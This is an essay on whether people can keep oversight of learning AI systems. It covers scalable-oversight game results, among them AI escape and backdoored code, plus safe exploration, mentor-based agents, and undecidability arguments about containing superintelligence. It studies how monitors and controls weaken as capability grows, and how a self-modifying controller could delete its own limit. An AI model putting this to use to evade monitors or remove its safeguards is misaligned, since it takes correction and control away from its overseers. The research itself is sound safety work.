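| Mafia | Five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge tries to pick the correct side | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer tries to spot a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping in a simulated story | 9.4% |

The result for Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. Engels and colleagues found that success generally falls further as the gap widens.

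These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose the final opponent is 1,000 points stronger than the first overseer, and each extra point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. If the game gives an overseer a 600-point advantage over an equally able opponent, the formula used by Engels and colleagues gives a 9% chance of success with one step and 62% with six. If the advantage is only 200 points, the chance is 1% with one step and at best about 3% with several. Nesting therefore works well only for tasks that strongly favour the overseer.

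The games are simple, the researchers told the models to be deceptive instead of training them to deceive, and the models are well behind those of late 2026. So the results are better evidence of how oversight weakens as the gap grows than of how often it would fail in practice. They also show that greater ability doesn't always help the opponent. Stronger debaters did no better against a given judge, although stronger judges did better. In Backdoor Code, stronger models were more likely to produce a working backdoor but no better at hiding a working one.

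Even a low failure rate is a problem if the process has to be repeated. Engels and colleagues propose measuring a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to one half. If each round of nested oversight has a 10% chance of permanent failure, the half-life is about six and a half rounds.

Even a capable overseer can fail. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine language models as safety monitors. In the easiest version of the task, a 20-line program could detect every leak by checking for a simple mismatch, yet the models averaged only 60.9% accuracy. The study found no detectable link between a model's general capability and the size of its shortfall, although nine models are too few to reveal a weak one. When the researchers told models what to compare, accuracy rose to 99.7% and 100%. Part of the shortfall remains unexplained, but it seems that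 a good instruction can sometimes improve oversight more than a better model can.

Another way to amplify oversight is to combine many weak overseers. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) does this by comparing each action *a* with a baseline action *a*ₒ. If *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is overseer *i*'s score for an action in situation *s*, the penalty is

Δ(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*ₒ)|.

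If three overseers' scores for a new schedule differ from their scores for the usual one by 0.2, 0 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.7. One overseer that notices a danger is enough to raise the penalty. But if they all miss the same danger, every difference is zero and so is the penalty, however many overseers there are.

Cost or negligence can also leave oversight capacity unused, according to *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), which defines the oversight gap as the oversight a process needs minus the oversight it gets. Reliance on AI may reduce that capacity. Bodkin and colleagues cite experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers who used AI to learn a new software library understood it less well.

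### A learner that helps to keep the bound

The argument also counts everything the learner does as a disturbance. The law itself doesn't require this, since it doesn't specify what counts as part of the regulator, and a learner that is trying to keep the bound should count as part of it.

The result depends heavily on whether the learner's behaviour adds to the disturbances or counters them. Suppose the bottle factory faces 12 bits of outside disturbance, the manager has 3 bits of responses, and the learner has 10 bits of behaviour, all independent and with no help from the environment. If the learner's behaviour is all disturbance, the outcomes vary by at least 12 + 10 − 3 = 19 bits. If the learner uses all of it to counter the outside disturbances, the sum is 12 − 10 − 3, which is below zero, so the law no longer rules out perfect regulation. As the learner grows, the first figure rises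 and the second falls further. Everitt and Hutter, whom Yampolskiy quotes, similarly argue that greater intelligence is no threat in a system that tries only to help people achieve their own goals.

The guarantee then depends on the learner's aims instead of the overseer's capacity, and those aims might change as it learns. A learner can also help maintain one bound while putting another at risk, for example by keeping every furnace at a safe temperature but filling the warehouse.

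Even a willing learner has to find out what people want, so a team still has to answer its questions. If the number of questions that only people can answer stays about the same, a team of fixed size can keep up forever. It can also keep up if people can explain their wishes once, as someone who builds a thermostat makes 1,000 bits' worth of choices and then leaves it to run. If the number of questions grows with the learner's abilities, the team will fall behind. Nobody has shown which of these will happen, and the answer may differ from one bound to another.

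People also need to decide when to step in. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models this decision as a game in which the person is an active player, and proves that minimal oversight can be compatible with safety guarantees under certain conditions. But it also cites work by Kenton and colleagues in which weak language models could judge stronger ones in some settings, though not when the capability gap was too large.

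### Control of outcomes and control of the AI

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals that are not a foregone conclusion and to achieve them reliably. This definition starts from what people want to achieve, whereas discussions of "losing control" usually mean that people can no longer constrain an AI system. By this definition, nobody controls the sunrise, because it happens whatever anyone does. A farmer who has a great harvest but cannot cook will still go hungry, so control over one thing doesn't always bring control over what matters.

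Chin and colleagues list four things that control requires: the ability to set and reset goals, a working control loop, requisite variety, and enough agreement between the goals of the different parts. Variety here depends on what a system will do as well as what it can do, including how often it can intervene and whether its decision-making will use all its power. If the bottle company's managers can halt production but never would during the busy season, they have no more variety in that season than managers without the authority.

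In the requisite-variety argument, the learner's variety includes everything it can do, which is right for a worst-case guarantee. An overseer could leave out some actions if it had good evidence that the learner would never take them. But if the learner keeps changing, the fact that it hasn't done something yet is weak evidence that it never will.

People can also lose control without any AI gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the examples of courts swamped with AI-generated fake evidence and journals swamped with fake papers. Each item may be easy to reject, but together they exceed what judges and editors can examine. This supports the requisite-variety argument in one respect, because disturbances can outgrow a regulator even if nothing is trying to defeat it. The bottle company could have the same trouble with perfectly obedient agents if they wrote more reports than its managers could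 read.

It also follows that people may keep control of an outcome without controlling the AI. The employee who checks the warehouse once a day knows almost nothing about what the agents are doing, but she can still keep the warehouse from overflowing by ordering production to stop. She loses this ability if an agent can alter the stock count or override her order, so even this simple bound requires enough control over the agents to prevent both.

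## Whether a system can learn its limits without crossing them

The employee who halts production before the warehouse overflows knows how much the warehouse can hold and what halting production will do. Often nobody knows such things beforehand, and the learner has to find out by trial which actions are dangerous. The most direct way to find a limit is to cross it, so guaranteeing that the learner never does requires another source of information.

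### Regulation by error

Some regulators react to a threat, and others only to its effects. A mouse that sees a cat coming can reach its hole before the cat strikes. A thermostat in a water bath responds to a cold flask only once the water has begun to cool. The human body also responds to effects when it makes more red blood cells after a long shortage of oxygen in the tissues, whether the cause is heart disease or life at high altitude.

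Ashby's game shows why a regulator that relies on effects can never be perfect. In the original version, R saw which row D had chosen. Now R sees only the outcome, and a fixed rule turns each outcome into a response. As before, no column repeats a letter. A short proof by contradiction follows:

1. Suppose two different disturbances end in the same outcome.
2. R sees the same outcome both times, so it makes the same response, and both cases lie in one column.
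3. Different rows of one column have different letters, so the two outcomes must differ after all.

Whatever rule R follows, each disturbance therefore produces a different outcome, so the outcomes vary as much as the disturbances do. If R could hold the outcome constant, it would cut off the information it learns from.

The proof counts outcomes but doesn't measure how far apart they are. Suppose a draught would shift the temperature of a water bath by *d* degrees, and the regulator corrects by nine times the remaining error *x*. Then *x* = *d* − 9*x*, so *x* = *d*/10. Draughts that would shift the water by up to 5° either way now shift it by at most half a degree. Different draughts still leave different errors, as the proof requires, but if the target is 36.5°C, every resulting temperature lies inside the acceptable set of 36° to 37°.

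A regulator that stores past errors can compensate better for a lasting disturbance. If a draught cools the water by 3° and the heater adds 3° from the next minute on, the error disappears for as long as the draught continues. But the first error is still the full 3°, and when the draught stops, the water is 3° too warm until the heater adjusts again.

Ashby thought this imperfection often hardly matters, because in many cases harm comes gradually. A land animal passes through many stages of dehydration before it dies of thirst, and if it reverses the process halfway, its regulation has saved its life even though it didn't keep the animal comfortable. Small errors can prevent large ones only if they come first and leave enough time to respond.

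### What trial and error needs

An ultrastable system such as the homeostat also depends on small errors, which is why the values that trigger a new trial have to lie inside the lethal limits. If a danger sets off no trigger, the system does nothing about it. Ashby cites Boyd and Nie's report of a seven-year-old girl who was healthy except that she felt no pain. When she was one, her parents noticed that her arm was crooked, and an X-ray showed a recent fracture and dislocation. She had not complained, and she showed no sign of pain when doctors reset the arm without an anaesthetic. At the seaside she crawled over rocks until she tore the skin from her hands and knees. At home her mother several times smelt burning flesh and found her leaning against the hot stove.

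The stove burned her as it would burn anyone, but nothing made her move away. Other animals have a similar gap in their defences. They spit out strychnine, which is intensely bitter, but have no defence against a poison without taste or smell. A learning program can likewise keep every variable it monitors within limits while ruining one it doesn't monitor.

A trigger doesn't help if the harm comes suddenly. Ashby imagined a homeostat controlling a relay that releases a powerful spring only if the homeostat passes through one particular state. The spring then drags the magnets away from the centre. The homeostat would do nothing to avoid that state, because the states around it give no warning. Animals fail in the same way. A pike chasing minnows swims into a glass plate because it sees only clear water until its nose hits the glass. People who poison vermin exploit this weakness by making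 the first dose lethal.

The delay between trials also matters, because a system that changes its behaviour too soon may abandon a good setting before the benefit appears, while one that waits too long may let a bad setting do serious damage. Suppose the controller of one of the bottle factory's furnaces starts trying new settings at 1,550°C, and the furnace is damaged at 1,600°C. The controller gives each setting two minutes, and a bad setting raises the temperature by up to 5° a minute. Each failed trial can therefore use up 10° of the margin, which leaves room for only five trials. If each setting has a one in ten chance of working, the chance that all five fail is 59%. Trials of thirty seconds would leave room for twenty and cut this to 12%, provided that thirty seconds is long enough to tell a good setting from a bad one.

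### A controller that doesn't know which way to push

A small example makes it possible to see exactly what a system has to know beforehand. A quantity *x* starts at 1 and doubles at each step unless the controller acts. The controller chooses a number *u*, and the next value is

*x*′ = 2*x* + *bu*,

where *b* is either +1 or −1. The controller doesn't know which, just as an automatic pilot doesn't know whether a mechanic has connected the ailerons backwards. Its task is to keep *x* between −1.5 and 1.5.

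No first action can guarantee this. The next value of *x* will be either 2 + *u* or 2 − *u*, and the larger is 2 + |*u*|, which is never below 2. If *b* were known, choosing *u* = −2*b* would bring *x* to 0 in one step.

If the limit were 2.1, the controller could learn *b* safely by using *u* = 0.1 as a probe. The next value would be 2.1 if *b* is +1 and 1.9 if *b* is −1. Either result reveals *b*, and the next action can bring *x* to 0. A smaller probe would also work if the sensor were precise enough. If readings can be wrong by up to 0.05, the probe has to be larger than 0.05, because otherwise both values of *b* could produce the same reading.

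The controller can even stay within the original limit of 1.5 if it probes early enough. When *x* is 0.7, a probe of 0.1 takes it to 1.5 at most. But to work out that 0.7 is early enough, the designer has to know that *x* doubles at each step, that *b* is no larger than 1, and how accurate the sensor is. If *b* could be 1,000, the same probe might push *x* past 100. The controller learns only the sign of *b* from the probe, and the guarantee that the probe is safe comes entirely from what the designer already knew.

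### Controllers that search until something works

Control engineers have proved that a controller can succeed with much less knowledge than this. A universal stabiliser tries possible controllers from a list, switching to the next whenever the current one fails to bring the system under control. It resembles a homeostat that is certain to have a suitable setting on its list and to reach it.

In the example, the list needs only two entries, *u* = −2*x* and *u* = 2*x*. The right one brings *x* to 0 in one step, and the wrong one multiplies *x* by four. The designer can therefore tell in advance that if *x* starts at 1, it will never go above 4.

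Now suppose that *b* can be any number except zero. If the controller uses *u* = −*kx*, the next value is (2 − *bk*)*x*, so *x* shrinks when *bk* is between 1 and 3. The controller tries *k* = 1, −1, 2, −2, ½, −½, 4, −4, ¼, −¼ and so on, moving to the next value whenever *x* fails to shrink. Whatever *b* is, some *k* on this list puts *bk* between 1 and 3, because the values of each sign are spaced by factors of two and the top of that range is three times its bottom. The search therefore ends after a finite number of trials, and from then on *x* shrinks towards 0.

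It follows that *x* stays bounded for every possible *b*. But if *b* is 1,000, the first four trials multiply *x* by −998, 1,002, −1,998 and 2,002, which takes it to about four trillion. The first suitable value, 1/512, is the 37th on the list. No controller can guarantee one limit that holds for every *b*, because any nonzero action could push *x* past any given number if *b* were large enough, and if the controller does nothing, *x* keeps doubling.

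Mårtensson (1985) proved that a search of this general type can stabilise a linear system even if the designer knows only how many state variables some successful controller would need. Fu and Barmish (1986) also assumed that the system belongs to a known, bounded collection, so that a finite list of controllers can cover every case. With a finite list, a designer who can limit the damage from each wrong controller can also calculate a limit for the whole search. That limit may be too large to be useful. For example, if five wrong controllers could each multiply the state by four, the designer can promise only that the state will not exceed 1,024 times its starting value.

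### The loss of the X-15-3

An accident in 1967 showed how an adaptive controller can fail outside the conditions it handles well. The X-15-3, the third of the X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft, carried an adaptive flight controller called the MH-96. In thin air, a control surface such as the tail has to move a long way to turn the aircraft, but the same movement in dense air would turn it violently. The MH-96 therefore adjusted its gain, which is how strongly it responded to a given error. It raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly, and lowered it when the oscillation grew. In Ashby's terms, it used a small error to avoid a large one.

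On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams was flying the X-15-3 at about 230,000 feet and near five times the speed of sound when he lost control. At 10:33:39 he reported that the aircraft seemed "squirrelly", and 22 seconds later that he was in a spin. The aircraft came out of the spin after three turns and entered a steep upside-down dive. At 10:34:37 the MH-96 adaptive controller began an oscillation that swung the control surfaces between their limits at their top speed of 26 degrees a second. According to the usual account, the oscillation also kept the controller from lowering its gain as the air grew denser. Seventeen seconds after the oscillation began, the aircraft started to break up, and Adams was killed.

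Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reproduced the aircraft's behaviour in a simulation that included a detailed model of the MH-96. They also propose a modern adaptive controller they call "provably correct". Such a proof is valuable, but it covers only a controller and a model of an aircraft, and the controller was not all that went wrong in the accident. Orr, Statler and Barshi also trace the accident to failures of electrical power and instruments, which affected the pilot's decisions, and to oversights in the design of the interface between pilot and machine. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues reviewed these interactions for NASA, which commissioned the work to reduce the risk to new aerospace systems.

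The accident is therefore weak evidence against adaptive control in general, but stronger evidence that a warning signal can stop working when someone most needs it. The MH-96 relied on lowering its gain to reduce its oscillation, and in the dive it could no longer do so.

### Agents that have to try everything

Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids these dangers by assuming that a learner can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) examines what happens without this assumption. An agent is asymptotically optimal if, in every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate, its expected reward approaches the best it could still get from its current position. This standard is lower than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into a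 trap can still meet it by doing as well as possible from there.

They prove that, for any event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause or undergo that event, or reach a point where the event is no longer accessible to it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, the agent ends up either destroyed or, as they put it, incapacitated. The main argument runs as follows:

1. Suppose the agent tries some course of action only a finite number of times, although it keeps getting opportunities.
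2. There is a possible world that matches the agent's experience exactly, but in which one more attempt would bring the highest reward forever.
3. The agent would behave the same way in that world, so it would miss the reward and would not be asymptotically optimal there.
4. An agent that is asymptotically optimal in every world must therefore try every course of action infinitely often.
5. If one of them has at least a fixed chance *ε* of destroying the agent each time, the chance of surviving *n* attempts is at most (1 − *ε*)ⁿ, which approaches zero.

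If each attempt carries a 1% risk, the chance of surviving 500 attempts is about 0.7%. The proof assumes that the real world doesn't already offer nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had them could stop exploring. One of the three researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

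The theorem applies to overheating a furnace as well as to an agent's destruction. A learner that is guaranteed to find the best behaviour in every possible world will eventually overheat the furnace unless it loses the opportunity to do so. An overseer can deliberately remove that opportunity, for example with a safety filter that blocks dangerous actions. Cohen and colleagues call the loss of opportunity incapacitation because an advanced agent with no way to destroy itself would probably be unable to do much else either. Preventing an agent from overheating a single furnace may reduce its abilities only slightly.

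The other option is to give up the guarantee that the agent will find the best behaviour. In one of their examples, a safe action always pays 0.5. A risky action pays nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on, and the agent initially gives even odds that the date will never come. At first the risky action is worth trying. Once it has failed at step 100, another attempt is worth at most about 0.455, less than the safe action, so an agent that maximises its expected reward stops exploring. It may then miss a reward that would have begun at step 101. Accepting that risk seems sensible where a failed attempt could be fatal.

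### Pessimism and precedent

An agent can also leave the exploring to someone else. Mentee, an agent designed by Cohen and colleagues, sometimes lets a mentor choose its next action, and does so more often when it expects to learn more from the result. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the probability that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. This approach assumes that the mentor will not cause the disaster the agent is supposed to avoid.

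They acknowledge that if the mentor can recognise risky actions as they arise, it's better to have the mentor block them and otherwise leave the agent alone. But a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent began to carry it out. In such cases it is safer for the agent to learn from what the mentor does than to depend on the mentor to block dangerous actions.

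*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans cautiously and can defer to a mentor. The agent has many models of how the world might work and gives each a probability. At each step it takes the most probable models until their combined probability reaches *β*. It scores each plan by the lowest expected reward under any of these models, and chooses the plan with the highest score. It defers to the mentor if every plan scores zero, and sometimes when it estimates that the mentor could do much better.

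The result is a guarantee about events that have never happened before. Take any such event, for example a furnace exploding. Among the agent's models is one that matches the real world exactly until a furnace explodes, after which all rewards are zero forever. Nothing the agent observes before an explosion can count against this model without counting equally against the true one. If *β* is high enough, the model stays on the agent's list, and every plan that would cause an explosion has a worst case of zero. The agent then chooses another plan or asks the mentor. Cohen and Hutter prove that the probability that the agent never causes the event for the first time is at least

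1 − (1 − *β*)/(*cw*),

where *w* is the probability that the agent first gave to the true model, and *c* is the probability of the disaster model as a fraction of *w*.

The designers do not have to define the event or even think of it, which partly answers the worry about dangers that nobody has named. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If *w* is 1% and the disaster model is a thousandth as probable, *cw* is 0.00001. The formula then guarantees nothing when *β* is 95%, and a 99% guarantee requires a *β* of 99.99999%. Cohen and Hutter point out that *w* could be much larger if the agent first watched the mentor act for a long time.

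The guarantee also covers only the first occurrence of an event. If the mentor once lets a furnace overheat, the guarantee no longer applies to overheating furnaces. The method requires far too much computation except with very simple sets of models.

Pessimism discourages novelty but doesn't eliminate it. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin to choose heads or tails, and heads gives twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, however high *β* is. It can therefore improve on its mentor while probably never being the first to cause a given disaster. But more complicated events usually have a smaller *c*, so a fixed level of pessimism can't protect equally well against every event.

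### Asking for help

An agent that asks its mentor about everything is safe but saves nobody any work. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) asked how far an agent can cut back on its questions. At each step, their agent faces a situation and either acts or asks what the mentor would do. A wrong action may cause irreparable harm, with a probability the agent never observes. Over the whole run, the agent must be almost as safe as the mentor would be.

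Their first theorem shows that if the share of steps on which the agent asks for advice falls to zero as the run gets longer, then in the worst case its chance of causing a catastrophe approaches 100%, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, each with its own safe action, so that advice about one section is useless in the others. For example, suppose there are 10,000 sections and a million steps, and the agent asks 1,000 questions. In at least 9,000 sections it has no advice and can only guess between two actions. If it guesses wrong about 450,000 times, and each wrong guess carries an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe, its chance of avoiding one is roughly 1 in 77,000.

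Plaut and colleagues also prove that an agent can succeed under two main assumptions:

- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor's way of choosing actions belongs to a known class that standard methods could learn if mistakes were harmless.
- **Local generalisation.** What the mentor would do in one situation is almost as safe in a very similar one.

The agent mostly follows a standard learning method, but asks for help when its situation is too different from those in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. The learning method keeps mistakes rare, and they stay mild because the agent acts alone only where it has advice about something similar. As the run gets longer, the added chance of catastrophe over the whole run and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help both approach zero.

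That paper dealt only with avoiding catastrophe and left open whether an agent could also earn high rewards when its actions permanently change its surroundings. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, prove that it can. They illustrate the difficulty with an agent that has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. With no other information, no learning method can guarantee the right choice. Researchers have avoided this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, by giving it knowledge in advance, or by letting it ask for help.

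The new guarantee compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same state but follows a separate path. An agent that falls into a trap therefore can't meet the guarantee just by making the best of the trap, although it could still be asymptotically optimal that way. The average gap between the agent's rewards and the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks for help.

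However, the share of questions may fall extremely slowly. If *n* numbers describe a situation and the run lasts *T* steps, the guaranteed share falls roughly in proportion to *T*^(−1/(2*n* + 2)). Leaving out the other factors in the formula gives a rough idea of the scale:

| Numbers describing a situation | Share of steps with questions in a run of a million | Length of run needed for a share of 1% |
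|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 10⁸ steps |
| 10 | 53% | 10⁴⁴ steps |
| 100 | 93% | 10⁴⁰⁴ steps |

The bottle factory's employee can give one verdict for every 5,000 of the agents' actions. Even if a single number described each situation, the same formula would guarantee a rate of questions that low only after about 6 × 10¹⁴ actions, which would take the agents some 700,000 years. These are worst-case guarantees, and a practical system might need far fewer questions. Plaut and colleagues expect that providing examples at the start would help considerably, because the agent would no longer have to ask about every kind of situation.

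The agent also has to measure perfectly how similar two situations are, which means always recognising when a situation is unfamiliar. Nobody knows how to build a detector that reliable. The theorem also guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. That may be enough for a surgical robot that learns from a surgeon, but the bottle company wanted a program to find schedules its engineers had not thought of.

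Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn caution from experiences that are bad but not catastrophic, as someone who has survived food poisoning may be more careful about food. Their model does not include such experiences, although Ashby's regulators learn only from them.

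## Whether the behaviour of a self-changing program can be proved in advance

When a learner can't safely test a danger and has no mentor to ask, its overseer can still examine its program. Engineers could in principle read the program before running it and prove what it will do. Since the 1930s, however, mathematicians have known that no single method can do this for every program. The theorems still allow proofs about many programs that engineers design to be provable, although some researchers conclude that nobody can guarantee the safety of a highly capable AI.

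### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

A program that counts down from ten to zero halts, and one that counts upwards from one never does. The halting problem is to find one method that can always determine, in a finite time, whether any given program will halt on any given input. Running the program isn't enough, because a program that is still running after a year might halt the next day or run forever.

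Turing proved that no such method exists. A modern version of the argument goes as follows:

1. Suppose a program *H* always answers correctly whether a given program halts on a given input.
2. Write a program *D* that takes the text of any program, asks *H* whether that program halts when given its own text, and then does the opposite. If *H* answers "halts", *D* runs forever. If *H* answers "runs forever", *D* halts.
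3. Give *D* its own text. Whatever *H* answers about *D*, *D* does the opposite, so *H* is wrong.

*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) compares *H* to a library catalogue that predicts whether each book will have a sequel. The catalogue is wrong about an author who looks up the prediction and does the opposite.

A problem is undecidable if no method can solve it in every case. In 1953, Henry Gordon Rice proved that any question about what programs do is undecidable if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others. For example, suppose a method could tell whether any given program will ever open a furnace's gas valve fully. To find out whether a program *T* halts, an engineer could write a new program that runs *T* without connecting it to the valve, and then opens the valve fully. The new program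 fully opens the valve only if *T* halts, so the method would solve the halting problem, which is undecidable.

Rice's theorem does not cover questions about a program's text. An easy one to answer is whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, an example given in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026).

### The argument that superintelligence cannot be contained

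Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, apply this reasoning to an AI far more intelligent than any person. They call such a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm to people, and lets it act otherwise. Their argument has five steps:

1. A control strategy needs a procedure that decides whether a program will harm people, given the state of the world as its input.
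2. Consider a program that runs an arbitrary program *T* and then does something harmful. It harms people only if *T* halts.
3. A procedure that worked for every program would therefore solve the halting problem, so there is no such procedure.
4. A superintelligent machine must be able to run any program that any computer can run, on inputs of any complexity.
5. Deciding whether the machine will do harm is therefore as hard as deciding it for every program, so nobody can contain it.

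The first three steps apply Rice's theorem to harm and are sound, but the fourth is an assumption. The main reply, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary programs, since the problems people want solved are not arbitrary. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but Pythagoras' theorem still has a proof. The same reply applies to *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, which infers from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave unpredictably.

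The conclusion doesn't follow even if the machine can run any program. Suppose the bottle factory's AI can write and run any program, but a fixed last line of code replaces any gas setting above 200 with 200. Nobody can predict every setting, but it is trivial to prove that none will exceed 200, as long as the AI can't change that line or reach the valve by another route.

Containment, as defined, also requires more than safety, because the control strategy must allow every harmless action as well as stop every harmful one. An overseer who cares only about stopping harm can block any program that nobody has proved harmless. By Rice's theorem, the overseer will sometimes block a harmless program, but need never let a harmful one through. Alfonseca and colleagues concede that approximate solutions are possible but conclude that some small error rate will always remain. Under this rule, all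 the errors can be false alarms. Gumbau Mezquita describes a trilemma in which no verifier can be always right, always able to answer, and fast. An overseer can accept a verifier that sometimes gives no answer and block the program in those cases, though too many false alarms would make the AI useless.

Formal verification is the branch of computer science that proves programs correct. Alfonseca and colleagues dismiss it for superintelligence because it works only for restricted classes of programs, such as those for scheduling trains, whereas people want a superintelligence to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This is a strong objection to trying to prove that an AI will never harm anybody, but a much weaker one to trying to prove that a program will keep a gas valve within a set limit.

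The paper illustrates the practical difficulty with busy beavers, the programs that run for the most steps before halting among all programs of their size. When the paper appeared, the best five-state candidate was a program that two researchers had found in 1989, which halts after 47,176,870 steps. Nobody knew whether another ran longer before halting, because about 40 others seemed to run forever but nobody had proved it. In 2024, an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that the 1989 program holds the record. Particular cases of an undecidable problem can therefore be solved, but a proof about even a tiny program may take decades.

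### An arbitrary program with 1,000 steps and one byte

Limits on running time and output make these questions much easier. Suppose a runner gives an arbitrary program an input, lets it take at most 1,000 steps, and reads one byte of output, a number from 0 to 255. If the program hasn't finished by then, the runner outputs 0.

The engineers know without reading the program that it will stop within 1,000 steps and that its output will be one of 256 numbers. If they also want to know whether the output can ever exceed 200, they can try every input. With 16-bit inputs there are 65,536 cases, or at most about 66 million steps. A computer running a billion steps a second would finish in under a tenth of a second. With 64-bit inputs, the same check could take about 585,000 years. The question is decidable in both cases, but trying every input is practical only with 16-bit inputs. Alternatively,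 the runner can replace every output above 200 with 200, which makes the check unnecessary.

Knowing that a program always halts isn't enough to determine whether it will ever produce a particular output. For example, a program could accept a number *n* of any size, run *T* for *n* steps, and output 255 if *T* has halted by then and 0 if it hasn't. This program halts on every input, but whether it ever outputs 255 depends on whether *T* ever halts. Trying every input works only when the number of inputs is finite.

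The furnace can also become unsafe even if each byte is safe on its own. If the runner sets the gas once a minute, a setting of 200 might be harmless for one minute and dangerous for an hour. Ten settings in a row have 256¹⁰, or about 10²⁴, possible sequences. Instead of checking them all, engineers would use a model of how the furnace heats up to prove that some set of temperatures is invariant, meaning that a furnace that starts in the set stays in it.

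### Machines built to halt

Melo and colleagues recommend building AI systems from operations with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. An ordinary neural network without loops always halts, because it performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. Designers can then add a judge, a function that approves or rejects each output, and replace rejected outputs with a harmless default.

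The guarantee can fail when engineers put such a network in a loop. An AI agent calls a language model repeatedly until the model signals that the task is finished, so the agent may never halt even though each call does. Melo and colleagues suggest a step counter for the whole system, or a design that always ends in one of a few final states, perhaps 32, that specialists can examine one by one.

They acknowledge that a machine that halts may still do the wrong thing, that a decidable question may take far too long to answer, and that somebody has to supply the judge. They also propose giving the system a utility function with a growing penalty for time, such as

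*U* = *R*(*s*) − *αe*^(*βt*),

where *R*(*s*) is the reward for reaching state *s*, *t* is the running time, and *α* and *β* are positive constants. The penalty eventually exceeds any possible reward. But this stops only a system that really does maximise *U*, whereas a step counter works whatever the system wants.

Halting may also be the wrong property to prove. A glass furnace controller should keep running, finish each decision on time, and keep the furnace in an invariant set, meaning a set of states the furnace never leaves once it is inside. This can hold however long the controller runs.

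Gumbau Mezquita objects that no algorithm can certify a property across all finite machines, even though engineers can in principle check any single one. The impossibility follows from a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A self-modifying system might turn into any of these machines, which is a problem if it can keep adding hardware. But on a computer with *M* bits of memory, it can never have more than 2^*M* states, whatever it rewrites, so the check is finite, though impractically long for any ordinary computer.

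### Undecidability and open-ended evolution

Some kinds of open-endedness imply undecidability. Hernández-Orozco, Hernández-Quiroz and Zenil (2016), in *Undecidability and Irreducibility Conditions for Open Ended Evolution and Emergence*, study computable deterministic systems with infinitely many possible states. They call a state adapted if a short program can compute a description of the environment from it.

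A system is weakly open-ended if its complexity always eventually rises above its current level. By some measures of complexity, a program that lists every string of digits in order meets this condition, although it is entirely predictable. Strong open-endedness also requires that complexity never drops significantly. Its definition uses measures that count random strings as simple because they have no structure.

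They prove that if a system keeps returning to adapted states and these are open-ended in the strong sense, no algorithm can calculate when the adapted states will occur. The reasoning is roughly this:

1. Suppose a program could calculate the time of the *i*th adapted state for every *i*.
2. Anyone could then describe that state with a fixed program and the number *i*.
3. For infinitely many values of *i*, the number itself is random. The description then consists of a fixed amount of structure plus a random part, which these measures count as simple.
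4. The complexity of the adapted states therefore keeps dropping back to a low level, so the system is not strongly open-ended.

No algorithm can produce an infinite list of times when the system will be adapted, even if the list may leave some out. The theorem doesn't rule out bounds on the system's behaviour, however. If every state began with the same ten digits, the rest could still become more complex forever, while those ten would provably never change.

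The theorem doesn't apply to a computer with fixed memory, because such a computer has finitely many states. Hernández-Orozco and colleagues give one example of a strongly open-ended system, but running it would require solving the halting problem, so they don't show that any ordinary program is open-ended in this sense.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

A proof about a program may no longer hold once the program edits its own code. For example, a furnace controller could, on night *n*, run some program *T* for *n* steps and delete its own temperature limit if *T* has halted by then. An engineer can predict any single night's edit by running *T* for the same number of steps. But no general method can determine, for every *T*, whether the controller will ever delete the limit.

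Gumbau Mezquita makes the stronger claim that even if a system is known to be safe now, no algorithm can decide whether it will be safe after its next self-modification. He concludes that lasting safety certificates are possible only for systems that have stopped changing what they do. To support this, he proves that if an update rule makes at least one safe program unsafe, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether the update leaves its safety status unchanged.

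The stronger claim does not follow, and the paper's own example contradicts it. In that example, a program counts as safe if it gives an answer for every input, and the update removes its answers for every input except zero. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so anyone who knows that the present version is safe can predict that the next one won't be, although it is undecidable whether the present version is safe.

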